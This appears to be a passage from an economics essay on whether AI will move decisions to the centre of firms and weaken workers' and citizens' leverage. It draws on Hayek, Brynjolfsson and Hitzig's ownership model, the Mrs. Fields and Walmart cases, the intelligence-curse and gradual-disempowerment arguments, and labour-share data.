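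Firms that trust their managers might buy different software in the first place. To allow for this, the researchers used differences in adoption that had little to do with how a firm was run. The combined software spread from Walldorf, the German town where its leading supplier began, so they used a plant's distance from Walldorf to predict whether it had the software. For company networks, they used differences between countries in the cost of telecommunications. The results still held when they used these measures.

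But the two research groups disagree about the effect of the same software. Bloom and colleagues treat these combined systems as a source of information for plant managers, which makes the managers more independent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the systems let headquarters monitor distant branches and send them routines. A firm can use the systems either way, and can switch without buying anything new. The survey evidence favours independence, but it comes from factories, whereas Brynjolfsson's group is thinking of chains of shops and clinics.

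### Larger firms and better-off people

National concentration can rise while local concentration falls. Suppose ten towns each have one bakery, all equal-sized, and a chain opens a shop in every town and takes half the trade. The largest seller's share rises from 10% to 50% nationally but falls from 100% to 50% in each town, where customers can now choose between two bakeries. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Nicholas Trachter found this pattern in many American industries between 1990 and 2014. When a leading firm opened a new site, local concentration fell and stayed lower for at least seven years.

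This is a good reply to the claim that the national figures prove large firms can overcharge. Ma and colleagues similarly argue that a modest-sized rental company near the University of Chicago probably has more power over prices than most Walmart stores do. But the argument about AI is also about who makes decisions. Customers in the example are better off, but decisions about bread are more concentrated, because ten bakers used to set all the bread prices in ten towns and one head office now sets half of them.

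Industries that concentrated more also grew faster. In the 2022 working paper by Kwon and colleagues, the top 1% of firms' share of assets rose about four or five percentage points more in an industry whose output doubled over twenty years than in one whose output stayed flat. The link is weak, with growth accounting for only about 6% of the variation between industries, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that large firms got their position mainly by restricting supply. *Corporate Concentration Is Good for Productivity and Wages* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, goes further and argues that large firms pass their productivity gains on to workers and consumers. Profit margins haven't risen over the long run, which is consistent with that argument but doesn't show how much of the gains went to workers.

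Ordinary people can gain money and rights while large firms grow, as Americans did over the same century. This is the most serious difficulty for a simple story of decline. American women won the vote nationally in 1920, federal law protected the right to form unions from 1935 and set a minimum wage from 1938, and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 gave most Black southerners a vote they could use. Wages rose a great deal. The share of income going to the richest American households fell between the 1920s and the 1970s, while corporate assets became steadily more concentrated. In most industries, the labour share didn't decline before the 1980s.

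In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that higher productivity doesn't automatically raise wages. Suppose ten workers in a mill make 100 rolls of cloth a day, and a new machine lets two workers make the same amount. Output per worker has risen fivefold, but the owner has no reason to hire anyone or pay more. Wages rise if technology also creates new work, so that employers compete for staff, and if workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. Both depend on choices about what to invent and on institutions such as unions and elections.

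Their British case covers the Industrial Revolution. For most of the century before about 1840, textile machinery greatly increased output while real wages barely rose, working days grew longer and factory towns became filthy. After that, wages began to keep up with productivity. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute this to the many kinds of jobs that railways and newer industries created, and to the bargaining power that workers gained through factory laws, legal trade unions and a wider right to vote. In a Chicago Booth article, Ma similarly says that the social effects of large firms depend on how a country shares out the surplus, lets employees bargain and protects its democracy.

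This is a strong argument against treating the effects of technology as inevitable. It offers less reassurance about machines that replace people, because one of the two conditions is that employers want more workers, and unions are much less useful when they don't. In the 1830s and 1840s, Britain had some workers whom employers wanted more of and others whom they were replacing. Parliament limited the hours of women and young people in the textile mills in 1847, after years of campaigning by workers and their allies. The handloom weavers, whom power looms were replacing, had asked for a minimum wage in 1835, and Parliament refused.

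## How AI could move decisions to the centre of an organisation

Firms grew for a century, yet many head offices kept leaving decisions to their branches, partly because they had to. Branch managers have local knowledge that head office lacks, and without it head office may well make worse decisions than they do. If AI can collect and use that knowledge, head offices lose this reason to let other people decide.

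### Hayek's knowledge problem

The classic account of local knowledge comes from a dispute about socialism. In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently by setting prices and production targets. Friedrich Hayek, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), replied that no board could have that information. He conceded that a committee of experts might master the scientific knowledge, but he said that much useful knowledge is about a particular time and place. One person knows which cargo ships are about to sail half empty, and another knows of an unused machine or spare stock that could fill a gap in supplies.

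This kind of knowledge goes out of date quickly, and it is lost when it is turned into statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave decisions that depend on such knowledge to the "man on the spot".

The man on the spot also needs to know something about the rest of the world, and Hayek thought prices provided most of that information. If a source of tin dries up, the price of tin rises and people all over the world use less of it, and hardly any of them need to know why the price rose.

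Hayek's argument involves two obstacles to central planning. Someone has to get the knowledge to the centre, and someone there has to think about all of it at once. A technology could remove either obstacle without removing the other.

Hayek was also writing about whole economies. A firm already does a lot of central planning internally, but it buys and sells at market prices and loses customers to rivals when it plans badly. A very large, well-planned company therefore doesn't refute him, though it raises the question of how large the planned part of an economy can get.

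### Who should own the oven

Brynjolfsson and Benzell (2018), in *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy*, warned that gathering information in one place makes it easier to gather authority there too. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, developed a mathematical model of this idea. An organisation works better when the person making a decision has the relevant knowledge. It can either give the decision to whoever has the knowledge or send the knowledge to whoever makes the decision. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI makes the second option much easier.

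Their basic model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. Each café has assets, such as its premises and oven, and whoever owns them controls them in any situation the contract doesn't cover. The three parties first choose who will own the assets. Then each puts in effort that a contract can't specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally they produce and divide the proceeds. Effort takes time and energy, and each party keeps only part of what it creates, so everyone tends to do too little. The better ownership arrangement is the one that leads to more valuable effort.

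The model divides the proceeds using a rule called the Shapley value. Each party receives the average of what it would add by joining, taken over the six orders in which headquarters and the two managers could join. In three of these orders, a given manager joins before headquarters and has to work alone, because the model doesn't let the managers team up without headquarters. In one order the manager joins when only headquarters is there, and in two the manager joins after both of the others. The manager's reward for extra effort therefore has three parts, one for each case, with weights of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3.

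Let $v$ be what a little more effort adds when a manager works with headquarters and one oven. Two other quantities matter:

- $\lambda$ is the gain from coordination. If headquarters directs both ovens together, the same effort adds $\lambda v$, where $\lambda$ is at least 1.
- $\alpha$ is how much the manager can achieve alone. A manager who owns an oven but has no headquarters adds $\alpha v$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1.

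The complete team has all the ovens whoever owns them, so that part of the reward is the same either way. If managers own their ovens, the other two parts come to $v/6 + \alpha v/2$. If headquarters owns both ovens, they come to $\lambda v/6$, because a manager without an oven can do nothing alone. The managers therefore try harder under central ownership when:

$\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$

Owning the ovens never reduces headquarters' reason to make an effort, so this condition is enough for central ownership to produce more in total. If a manager alone can achieve a fifth of what the pair can, the condition holds when $\lambda$ exceeds 1.6. If the manager can achieve half, it holds when $\lambda$ exceeds 2.5. Central ownership can still produce more below these thresholds, for example when headquarters' effort matters much more than the managers'.

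### Putting Hayek into the model

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add local knowledge. Each oven is useless without knowledge of its own neighbourhood, and at first only the local manager can hold that knowledge. Even if headquarters owns both ovens, one sits idle when headquarters works with only one manager, so the gain from coordinating the two disappears. Central ownership then does not increase the effort headquarters makes, but it takes away what the managers could have earned alone. Decentralised ownership is therefore always better in this case, as Hayek concluded.

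The result reverses if AI makes the knowledge transferable, because headquarters can then own both the oven and the knowledge, and the first condition applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI does this by turning old paper records into searchable data, using recordings of people at work to learn skills they can't easily put into words, and finding patterns that nobody on the spot had noticed, as in fraud detection. Walmart's analysts can now use till data to find out who is loyal to peppermint ice cream, which Hayek's shopkeeper may once have known best.

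The second obstacle was thinking about everything at once. Suppose there are $N$ similar cafés and headquarters can process information about only $K$ of them in time to act on it. The sufficient condition becomes:

$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\alpha\right)$

This equals $1 + 3\alpha$ when there are two cafés and enough capacity for both. With ten cafés and $\alpha$ at 0.2, the expression in brackets is about 1.24. If headquarters can handle only two of the ten, $\lambda$ has to exceed about 6.2, so coordination would have to make a manager's effort more than six times as valuable. The threshold falls to about 2.5 if headquarters can handle five cafés, and to 1.24 if it can handle all ten. Only the capacity of headquarters differs between these cases, so a head office that buys enough processing capacity could find central control worthwhile even when the gains from coordination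 are quite small.

The threshold falls steeply partly because of how the model is built. It compares only two cases, one where headquarters owns every café and one where it owns none. A real company that could handle five cafés might run those five and leave the other five to their managers, so limited capacity would hold back centralisation less than the formula implies. The model also gives coordination the same multiplier whether it links two cafés or ten, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig admit is a strong assumption. They don't estimate $\lambda$ or $\alpha$ for any real business, so the model can indicate the direction of AI's effect on centralisation but not its size.

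The model also doesn't determine who should get the money. Suppose central ownership raises the total from 100 to 120 while the manager's share falls from 40 to 25. Under the model, this is an improvement because the total is higher. The parties in the model choose the arrangement together, so a manager could in principle demand compensation before agreeing. An employee usually can't do this when head office installs new software. In Emerson's terms, the manager now has nothing to fall back on, so the firm's advantage over the manager has grown.

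### Cookies by computer

Mrs. Fields Cookies tried something very like this in the 1980s. Debbi Fields opened a shop in Palo Alto in 1977 and wanted every later shop to run the same way. Her husband Randy had studied statistics and AI, and around 1985 the company began to put his software on cheap computers in its stores. The textbook chapter *Gaining Competitive Advantage with DSS* describes how it worked. The manager entered basic facts about the day, and the program calculated how many cookies of each type to bake, when to mix and bake them, and how much the store should sell each hour. It revised the plan as the day's sales came in. It also prepared orders for supplies and helped select job applicants for interview.

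In a 1987 magazine interview that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote, Debbi Fields explained that the company had taken decisions away from the stores: "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan." Her husband told Power (2004), in *Thought Leader Interview*, that he wanted to put Debbi in every store and free managers from paperwork so that they could look after customers. These accounts could both be accurate, since a manager who no longer plans the baking has more time for customers. But when asked about the future, he said the objective wasn't to support managers "but to eliminate them". People would still make the unusual decisions, but these come up so rarely that a company would need far fewer people to make them.

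The savings in staff were large. According to the company history *Mrs. Fields' Original Cookies, Inc*, head office had about 130 staff for some 500 stores in 1988. In 1987 the company bought a chain of 119 bakeries, and Randy Fields used his software to help cut the chain's administrative staff from 53 to three in four weeks.

The company then lost \$19 million in 1988 and closed 85 stores, and in 1993 its lenders took almost 80% of it in return for writing off \$94 million of debt. According to the history, the causes were over-rapid expansion into expensive sites, a recession, and Debbi Fields's insistence on managing personally instead of franchising, which means letting local owners run shops under the chain's name. The software may still have timed the baking well, since head office itself chose the sites and signed the leases. But one franchising consultant thought that a company expanding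 so fast in shopping malls couldn't supervise its stores closely enough, which is a version of Hayek's complaint. From 1991 the company did sell franchises, so some ownership passed to local owners after decisions had moved to head office.

Mrs. Fields owned its stores before it had the software, so the computers changed who made decisions but not who owned the stores. The example is stronger evidence for the model's claim that knowledge can be moved to the centre than for its claims about ownership.

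Computers could also move decisions away from the centre. In the late 1980s the snack maker Frito-Lay gave hand-held computers to ten thousand salespeople who drove delivery routes, and let them decide on promotions and on which products to offer. The same computers sent a record of every sale to headquarters, which gave it the information it would need to take those decisions back.

### Walmart, then and now

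Walmart completed a private satellite network in 1988, according to the Walmart Museum's timeline, and used it to collect sales data from every store. It had also begun building Retail Link, a data system that eventually cost \$4 billion, according to Time's *Data Driven Management* (2012). Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe the result as a network that behaved like one centrally optimised warehouse. Managers at headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, chose what and how much each store would stock, and the system generated the orders.

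Huey's *Will Wal-Mart take over the world?* (1989) describes a less automatic process. Just before Christmas 1988, Huey sat in on a meeting at Wal-Mart's headquarters, where about a hundred senior managers spent three hours going through a printout of stock and sales. One ordered a display of gift knives because the warehouses were full of them. The chief executive decided that the stores could sell 600,000 sets of cookware instead of 500,000. The decisions would reach every store manager by Monday, probably by phone.

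But almost everyone in the room had spent Monday to Thursday flying around to stores, and Huey thought the management was "anything but remote control". Department heads in the stores, who were hourly workers, saw cost and profit-margin figures that many companies kept from general managers. The greeter at the door of every Walmart began as an hourly worker's suggestion. So Walmart centralised many decisions but still depended on people to notice things in the stores and report them to Bentonville. An AI system that could detect and report the same things would remove the need for those trips, and perhaps for some of the people who made them.

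Walmart's shops didn't necessarily become more uniform. *Wal Mart*, a case study by Cisco, which supplied the company's network, credits Retail Link with a range of products better suited to local customers. A chain with good enough data can cater to local tastes and still decide everything centrally, so judging centralisation by how similar the shops look would miss much of it.

Retailers are now extending these systems with AI. *Dollar General deploys AI across distribution centers, stores* (Stroh, 2026) reports that the discount chain is using an AI platform to manage ordering schedules, delivery times and dealings with suppliers. Walmart uses AI and "digital twins", simulated copies of real operations, to plan its supply chain (Gross, 2026, *Walmart bets on AI and digital twins to shape its supply chain*). The cookie software made much the same kinds of decision. But large chains may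 have set ordering schedules centrally long before they had AI, so neither case is good evidence that store managers have recently lost control. Elsewhere the change was still mostly a plan. In *Are grocers making smart investments in back-end AI?* (Wells, 2026), experts advise grocers to prepare for operations run by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

Broader statistics don't show whether AI centralises decisions either. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of American retail spending in 1982 and only about a quarter by 2017. Spending became more concentrated in larger firms, which can happen without decisions inside those firms becoming more centralised. Bloom and colleagues surveyed plants about who made decisions, but their surveys predate today's AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list the effect of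 AI on who makes decisions inside firms as a question for future research.

### Knowledge that is hard to record

Some knowledge never gets into the data. Chicago Booth's *When It Makes Sense to Pay Suppliers Late* gives the example of an item that has run out in a store while the computer still lists it as in stock. Anyone looking at the empty shelf could see why recorded sales have fallen to zero, but the forecasting system treats the fall as a lack of demand, and the retailer may stop selling a popular product.

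Cameras and cheap sensors could fix that problem. Modern data also weaken Hayek's complaint about statistics, because a company no longer has to add up its sales into totals before sending them to head office. People who have a reason to distort what they report are harder to deal with. *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (Frey, 2025) describes Chinese officials who chased targets for the number of patents and filled the registries with filings of little value. A store manager whose bonus depends on a forecast has a similar temptation. Better AI may catch more of this, but people also have more reason to doctor their reports when head office bases more decisions on them.

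Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list other human advantages, including dexterity, reading faces, learning from a few examples and dealing with rare cases. They cite evidence that doctors did better than machines on rare diagnoses. These were advantages over the AI of 2025 and earlier, and later models are much better at difficult diagnosis. The case for local decisions shouldn't rest on this list, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expected many of the advantages to shrink. People's knowledge of their own preferences may remain an advantage for longer. Hayek pointed out that only individuals know how much their various aims matter to them, and people often work that out while choosing. A system that predicts their choices well could still leave them with less say in those choices.

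Another objection is that the model may be wrong about where the knowledge starts. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply to the paper, the economist Avi Goldfarb notes that much of the knowledge that is hard to write down sits at headquarters. A restaurant franchise already has a manual for most local decisions, while the franchisor holds the skill in marketing and managing supplies. If AI makes that skill transferable, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that their reasoning can also lead to this result, but think headquarters still has the advantage where the gains from coordination are large. Their disagreement is therefore partly about $\lambda$. A group of hairdressers, for example, probably gains much less from coordination than a chain that moves fresh food between hundreds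 of shops.

Goldfarb also questions whether a model of one firm supports conclusions about planned economies. That doubt seems right, because headquarters in the model can use prices from the outside market, while a planner who had absorbed the whole market would have no outside prices.

### Delays, laws and teams of machines

Some decisions have to be made locally because communicating over a distance takes too long. A trading program has to sit close to the exchange because milliseconds matter, a military drone may have to react before its operator can, and a rover on Mars can't wait several minutes for instructions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conclude that even an economy run entirely by AI would leave some choices to machines on the spot. This is a reason to put computers in many places, but it gives no extra power to the people there. The rover's owners on Earth still choose its destination,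 even though it finds its own way around rocks.

The same distinction matters for teams of AI agents. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite 2025 research by Mert Cemri and colleagues, which found that teams of language-model agents often did no better than a single agent and were sometimes less accurate. They take this as a sign that one strong central system may prevail. The finding may be out of date, since developers now run agents in large teams as well as singly. But even if teams now do better, they would spread power only if the agents worked for different people. A company that divides work among a thousand agents has spread out its computing, but its head office still controls them all.

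Laws can keep decisions local even when central control is more efficient. Competition authorities can block mergers, privacy rules can stop a company from pooling its data, and licensing rules require a qualified pilot or doctor. People may also want a human to make certain decisions, such as sentencing a criminal, even when the law doesn't require it. These limits protect local discretion only if they specify who decides. A rule that a human must approve every loan would allow a bank to replace its branch managers with a small team at headquarters that approves thousands of loans a day. A rule that the patient's own doctor must decide is stronger, though an employer can still make it awkward for the doctor to disagree with the software.

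### Discovery needs many attempts

The economic historian Frey argues that central control works for improving what people already know how to do, but that breakthroughs come from many people trying different things. The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first man into space, but its planned electronics centre at Zelenograd couldn't keep up with Silicon Valley. By 1980 Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones, and about two-thirds of Japanese industrial research went into improving processes. Japan then stalled when the important innovations shifted to software. In the United States, antitrust action against the computer maker IBM and the telephone company AT&T opened markets to newcomers, who built much of the internet economy.

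Suppose there are ten plausible ways to build something, and each has a 10% chance of working, independently of the others. If ten firms each try a different one, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. If a single planner picks one approach and spends ten times as much on it, the chance of success may remain close to 10%.

Historical comparisons between whole countries don't rule out many other explanations. The Soviet Union differed from California in more than how its electronics industry was organised, and Japan's stagnation also had financial causes. Frey also used test scores from 2025 to argue that making language models larger wouldn't produce breakthroughs in reasoning, and later models have scored higher.

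A large organisation could also run ten projects itself, and AI makes each attempt cheaper. That helps only if the projects differ. One committee, with one budget and one idea of what looks promising, may well fund ten versions of the same thing. An inventor it turns down has no one else to ask for funding, whereas an inventor in a competitive market can try another investor. Separate ownership doesn't guarantee variety either, because ten rival firms that ask the same AI model which approach to try may get the same answer.

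Frey's argument is also about the harm centralisation would do, which is a separate question from whether it will happen. A company can gain by controlling its branches more tightly even if the economy as a whole ends up with fewer new ideas. Competition corrects this only while independent rivals remain to develop new ideas, and a dominant firm can buy the most promising rivals. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow that local decisions may be worth more in periods of turbulence and innovation, so a head office could have the most to lose by taking decisions away from its branches when AI is changing business fastest.

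## What people lose when organisations no longer need their work

When head office centralises decisions about prices and stock, a café manager loses control over them but keeps some leverage, because the manager can resign and head office still needs somebody to run the café. A machine that could run the café alone would take away that leverage too.

### How being needed turns into influence

Suppose a baker adds \$300 a day to a bakery's income and earns \$200. If nobody else can do the job, the owner loses \$100 a day when the baker leaves, so the baker can bargain for up to \$100 more, in money, shorter hours or a say in the recipes. Then a machine becomes available that does the same work for \$150 a day. The owner has no reason to pay the baker more than that, although the baker is as skilled as before and the bread sells for the same price. If the baker accepts \$150, the owner may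 never buy the machine. The number of jobs would stay the same, but the baker would have lost income and bargaining power.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials, soldiers and police. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that states build schools, roads and fair courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. People have this kind of influence without bargaining, since a government that wants revenue has a reason to educate children even if they never ask. Other kinds work only if people act, by striking, refusing to pay tax or disobeying orders. The link between mass armies and the vote may be an example, though the evidence is only suggestive.

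AI could reduce how much a government earns from its citizens' work. The government would then gain less by educating them and lose less when they strike.

### The comparison with oil

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a resource, usually oil, instead of from taxing what its people produce. Such a government needs enough workers to extract and export the oil. It earns almost nothing from teaching everyone else to read, so it may not do so. Economists call the poor development record of many resource-rich countries the resource curse.

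Drago and Laine expect an "intelligence curse" that works the same way. Companies replace their staff with AI, and the income that workers used to earn goes to the owners of the AI and of the land, energy and computers it uses. The government then collects most of its revenue from a few large companies. It no longer gets a return on schools or support for the unemployed, and a country that pays for them anyway may fall behind rivals that spend the money on more AI. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's revenue.

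They think AI could be worse than oil in two ways. Oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop other industries. Oil states still need people to staff their armies and ministries, but AI might do that work too.

Oil money doesn't always lead to neglect, however. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014 each country earned a little over \$8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers provide welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. People whom the economy doesn't need can therefore still have influence if rulers fear they will revolt.

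Drago and Laine doubt that this would help against a ruler with advanced AI, because surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless. They add that a ruler who has bought off the public can go back to repression later. The history of oil states can't settle the point about drones, since none of those rulers had such weapons.

Norway is a more encouraging case for people in established democracies. It gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, has saved more than \$300,000 per person in a public fund, and remains one of the world's strongest democracies. Drago and Laine put this down to the honest officials and working courts Norway had before it found oil. They also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

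Norway isn't a full test, because most of its revenue comes from elsewhere and Norwegians still go to work. In a reply to *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong, a reader also objected that Norway and the Congo, another of the essay's examples, differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that institutions made the difference. That seems right, and it weakens the case for both the curse and the remedy. The same reader thought the scenario assumed that AI would stop improving after it could do every job but before it became dangerous.

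### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a broader argument about the economy, culture and the state. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, boycott a company or go on strike. They also steer them without trying to, because the systems can't run without people. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee because they want wages, and their customers can pay because they earn wages too, so the economy serves coffee drinkers without anyone planning it. If AI does the work and nothing replaces the wages, producers will make things for whoever still has money.

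The argument about culture relies on a comparison with biological evolution. Ideas have always needed human hosts, so a belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to disappear along with their communities. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such a belief going without people. This is the most speculative part of the paper, because it is unclear how to measure the harm an idea does to its hosts.

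The argument about the state is closer to familiar history and, like Mumford's essay, relies on the fact that a ruler's servants can disobey. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could replace soldiers, police and officials, and could also draft laws so complicated that citizens would need AI to understand them.

Government support may not fully protect people when the economy no longer needs their work. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies and sends every household a monthly payment as large as its old wages. Nobody is poorer, but in Emerson's terms the dependence has changed direction, because the government used to depend on households for tax and they now depend on it for everything they buy. The companies can also use their profits to lobby for a smaller payment. This is what Kulveit and colleagues mean when they say that fixing one system can shift the burden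 onto another.

This can happen without anyone intending harm. A company that insists on human managers may lose to a faster one that doesn't, and a country that insists on human generals may fear losing to a faster rival. Drago and Laine mostly describe owners and rulers gaining what everyone else loses. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the owners may lose control too, because they have to leave more and more decisions to systems they can't understand.

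That last step needs more support than the paper gives it. An AI company's profits belong to its shareholders, and if they spend the money on yachts, the economy still serves human wishes, though those of fewer people. People as a whole lose influence only if the owners also let AI systems decide how to spend the money, or if AI systems come to control property of their own. Competition could push owners to give up those decisions, but Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how strongly. They may also slightly overstate how much being needed protected people in the past, since early kings depended on farmers for grain and still took it from them.

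### When machines can stand in for workers

Both arguments predict that machines will take over most of the income people now earn from work. Whether that happens depends largely on how easily machines can stand in for people. A standard model of production writes output $Y$ in terms of capital $K$ (machines, buildings and software) and labour $L$:

$Y = \left[a K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-a) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$

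Here $a$ sets the relative importance of capital, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, which the model holds constant. An elasticity of 2 means that when wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machines, firms use about 20% more machines per worker. If competition pays each worker and each machine what the last one adds to output, then:

$\frac{\text{capital income}}{\text{labour income}} = \frac{a}{1-a}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$

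If labour starts with 60% of income, capital earns two-thirds as much as labour. If capital per worker then rises a hundredfold and the elasticity is 2, the exponent is 1/2, so the ratio of capital income to labour income rises tenfold, from 0.67 to 6.7, and labour's share falls to 13%. If the elasticity is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to a hundredth of its starting value and labour's share rises to 99%.

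The same hundredfold increase has these effects at different elasticities:

| Elasticity | Labour share | Output | Wage per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 1.7 times as high | 2.7 times as high |
| 1 | 60% | 6.3 times as high | 6.3 times as high |
| 2 | 13% | 21 times as high | 4.6 times as high |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1.5% | 41 times as high | unchanged |

Suppose a town has a hundred ovens for every baker. If each oven needs a baker, most ovens go unused, an extra oven is worth almost nothing, and the owners bid against each other for bakers. If the ovens can bake by themselves, each extra oven produces more bread, and the oven's owner gets the money from it.

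In the wage column, workers earn more when the elasticity is 2 and they get 13% of income than when it is 0.5 and they get nearly all of it, because output grows so much more. Workers can therefore become richer in absolute terms even as their share of income collapses. But wages would fall from 60% of the country's income to 13%, giving its government correspondingly less reason to care whether people could work. The model leaves out a great deal, including differences between workers and any bargaining over pay.

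### The dispute over *Capital in the 22nd Century*

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel apply this reasoning to the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because when the rich built more factories, the shortage of workers lowered the return on each factory and raised wages, so the growth in inequality corrected itself. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a close substitute for labour, at least in the United States.

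They expect AI and robotics to end this correction. Once machines can do everything, the share of income that goes to their owners rises towards 100%, and almost everything eventually belongs to those who were richest at the start, saved most and invested best. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises a related argument, which assumes that everyone has equally good AI advisers and earns the same return on their investments. The relative sizes of people's fortunes then never change, because nobody can move up by taking a good job or founding a company.

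We can't infer the elasticity for advanced AI from the 2,419 estimates, because they describe machines that needed operators. Trammell and Patel's forecast assumes that full automation will come, which they find hard to deny because it would be so valuable.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that capital's share can rise without getting close to 100%. In the production model with an elasticity of 2, cutting the labour share from 60% to 30% takes about 12 times as much capital per worker, and cutting it from 60% to 1% takes about 22,000 times as much. People will keep accumulating capital only if its return covers wear and obsolescence and still leaves savers the 3–5% a year that Albrecht thinks they require. Fast progress in AI makes chips obsolete sooner, which raises the return needed. Capital's share might therefore settle at 60% or 70%. Albrecht adds that until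 labour is worthless, a heavy tax on capital would hurt workers by leaving them with fewer machines.

This is a good answer to the claim that owners will get almost everything, but it responds less well to the worry that workers will lose bargaining power. A labour share of 30% would be half its traditional level, and the baker lost bargaining power as soon as a cheap machine went on sale.

Other critics doubt the scenario's assumptions. Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, lists several he finds unlikely to hold, including that AI takes over all labour and the world goes on supporting human life. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* finds it odd that machines so capable would still obey people and respect the property laws of 2025. If these objections are right, the future is less predictable, but people still don't regain their leverage. Stratechery also asks why it should matter who owns the robots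 if they can meet everyone's material needs. Ownership matters because the owner can stop supplying people, who would have little to offer in return.

### The labour share in 2026

The American labour share fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It had stayed roughly between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, as Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports. A different measure, pay and benefits as a share of the whole economy's income, fell to 49.6% in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) notes that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of that income.

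AI can't have caused most of the fall in US workers' share of national income. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the share for businesses outside farming had mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, long before companies could buy a capable language model. AI could have contributed to the recent drop of a point or two, but a national average can't separate its effect from other causes. The figures also cast doubt on the claim by Kulveit and colleagues in January 2025 that the American share had stayed remarkably stable at around 60% for over a century. They used a different data series, but the official one had been well below 60% for years.

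Employment has so far held up better than the labour share. Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, said in November 2026 that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers and some evidence that AI was adding jobs, but he saw signs that AI was replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors. According to Reuters, he thought much depended on whether AI companies kept competing until the technology became cheap and widely available, or a few of them kept the gains.

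Continued employment is weak evidence that people have kept their leverage, because workers can lose leverage without losing their jobs. Phillips reports that labour's bargaining position has worsened markedly in the past five years. This could be because employers have better alternatives, but it could also be because unions are weaker or employers are more concentrated. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking more direct signs, such as the share of output that AI produces and the fraction of major corporate decisions it makes.

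### Work that people want from people

Machines have replaced most human work before. Stratechery points out that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1% did two centuries later, and that people moved into jobs nobody had imagined, such as podcasting. But a sufficiently general AI might learn each new job as soon as it appeared, whereas a tractor couldn't do the office work that farmers' grandchildren took up. Stratechery's better argument is that people will want some things, including art, conversation and sex, from other people even if a machine can provide them equally well.

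That preference could in theory keep the labour share high however good machines become. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell's follow-up to the essay with Patel, gives a simple example in which people get satisfaction $u$ from machine-made goods $K$ and human work $L$:

$u = 10(1 - e^{-K}) + (1 - e^{-L})$

In this model, machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human work only one. But people value extra machine-made goods less as they get more of them, while the amount of human work is fixed. Someone who already has plenty of robot-made clothes, for example, would rather have a concert ticket than more clothes. If the amount of human work ($L$) is 1 and prices follow the value of one more unit, labour gets 9% of spending when the quantity of machine-made goods ($K$) is 1, 52% when it is 5, and 99% when it is 10.

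Trammell nevertheless thinks the labour share will probably fall, mainly because companies will invent new products instead of just making more of the same ones. Many people still love Coca-Cola's original drink, but its share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% now because firms kept inventing alternatives. Human company also takes time. People who spend an evening at a concert would miss the entertainment that machines could offer by then, so they might turn down even a free ticket. Other things, such as beaches and minerals, will stay scarce too. Trammell cites a 2023 study by Hubmer, which found that richer Americans spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods. The labour share fell anyway as the country got richer, because firms found new uses for capital.

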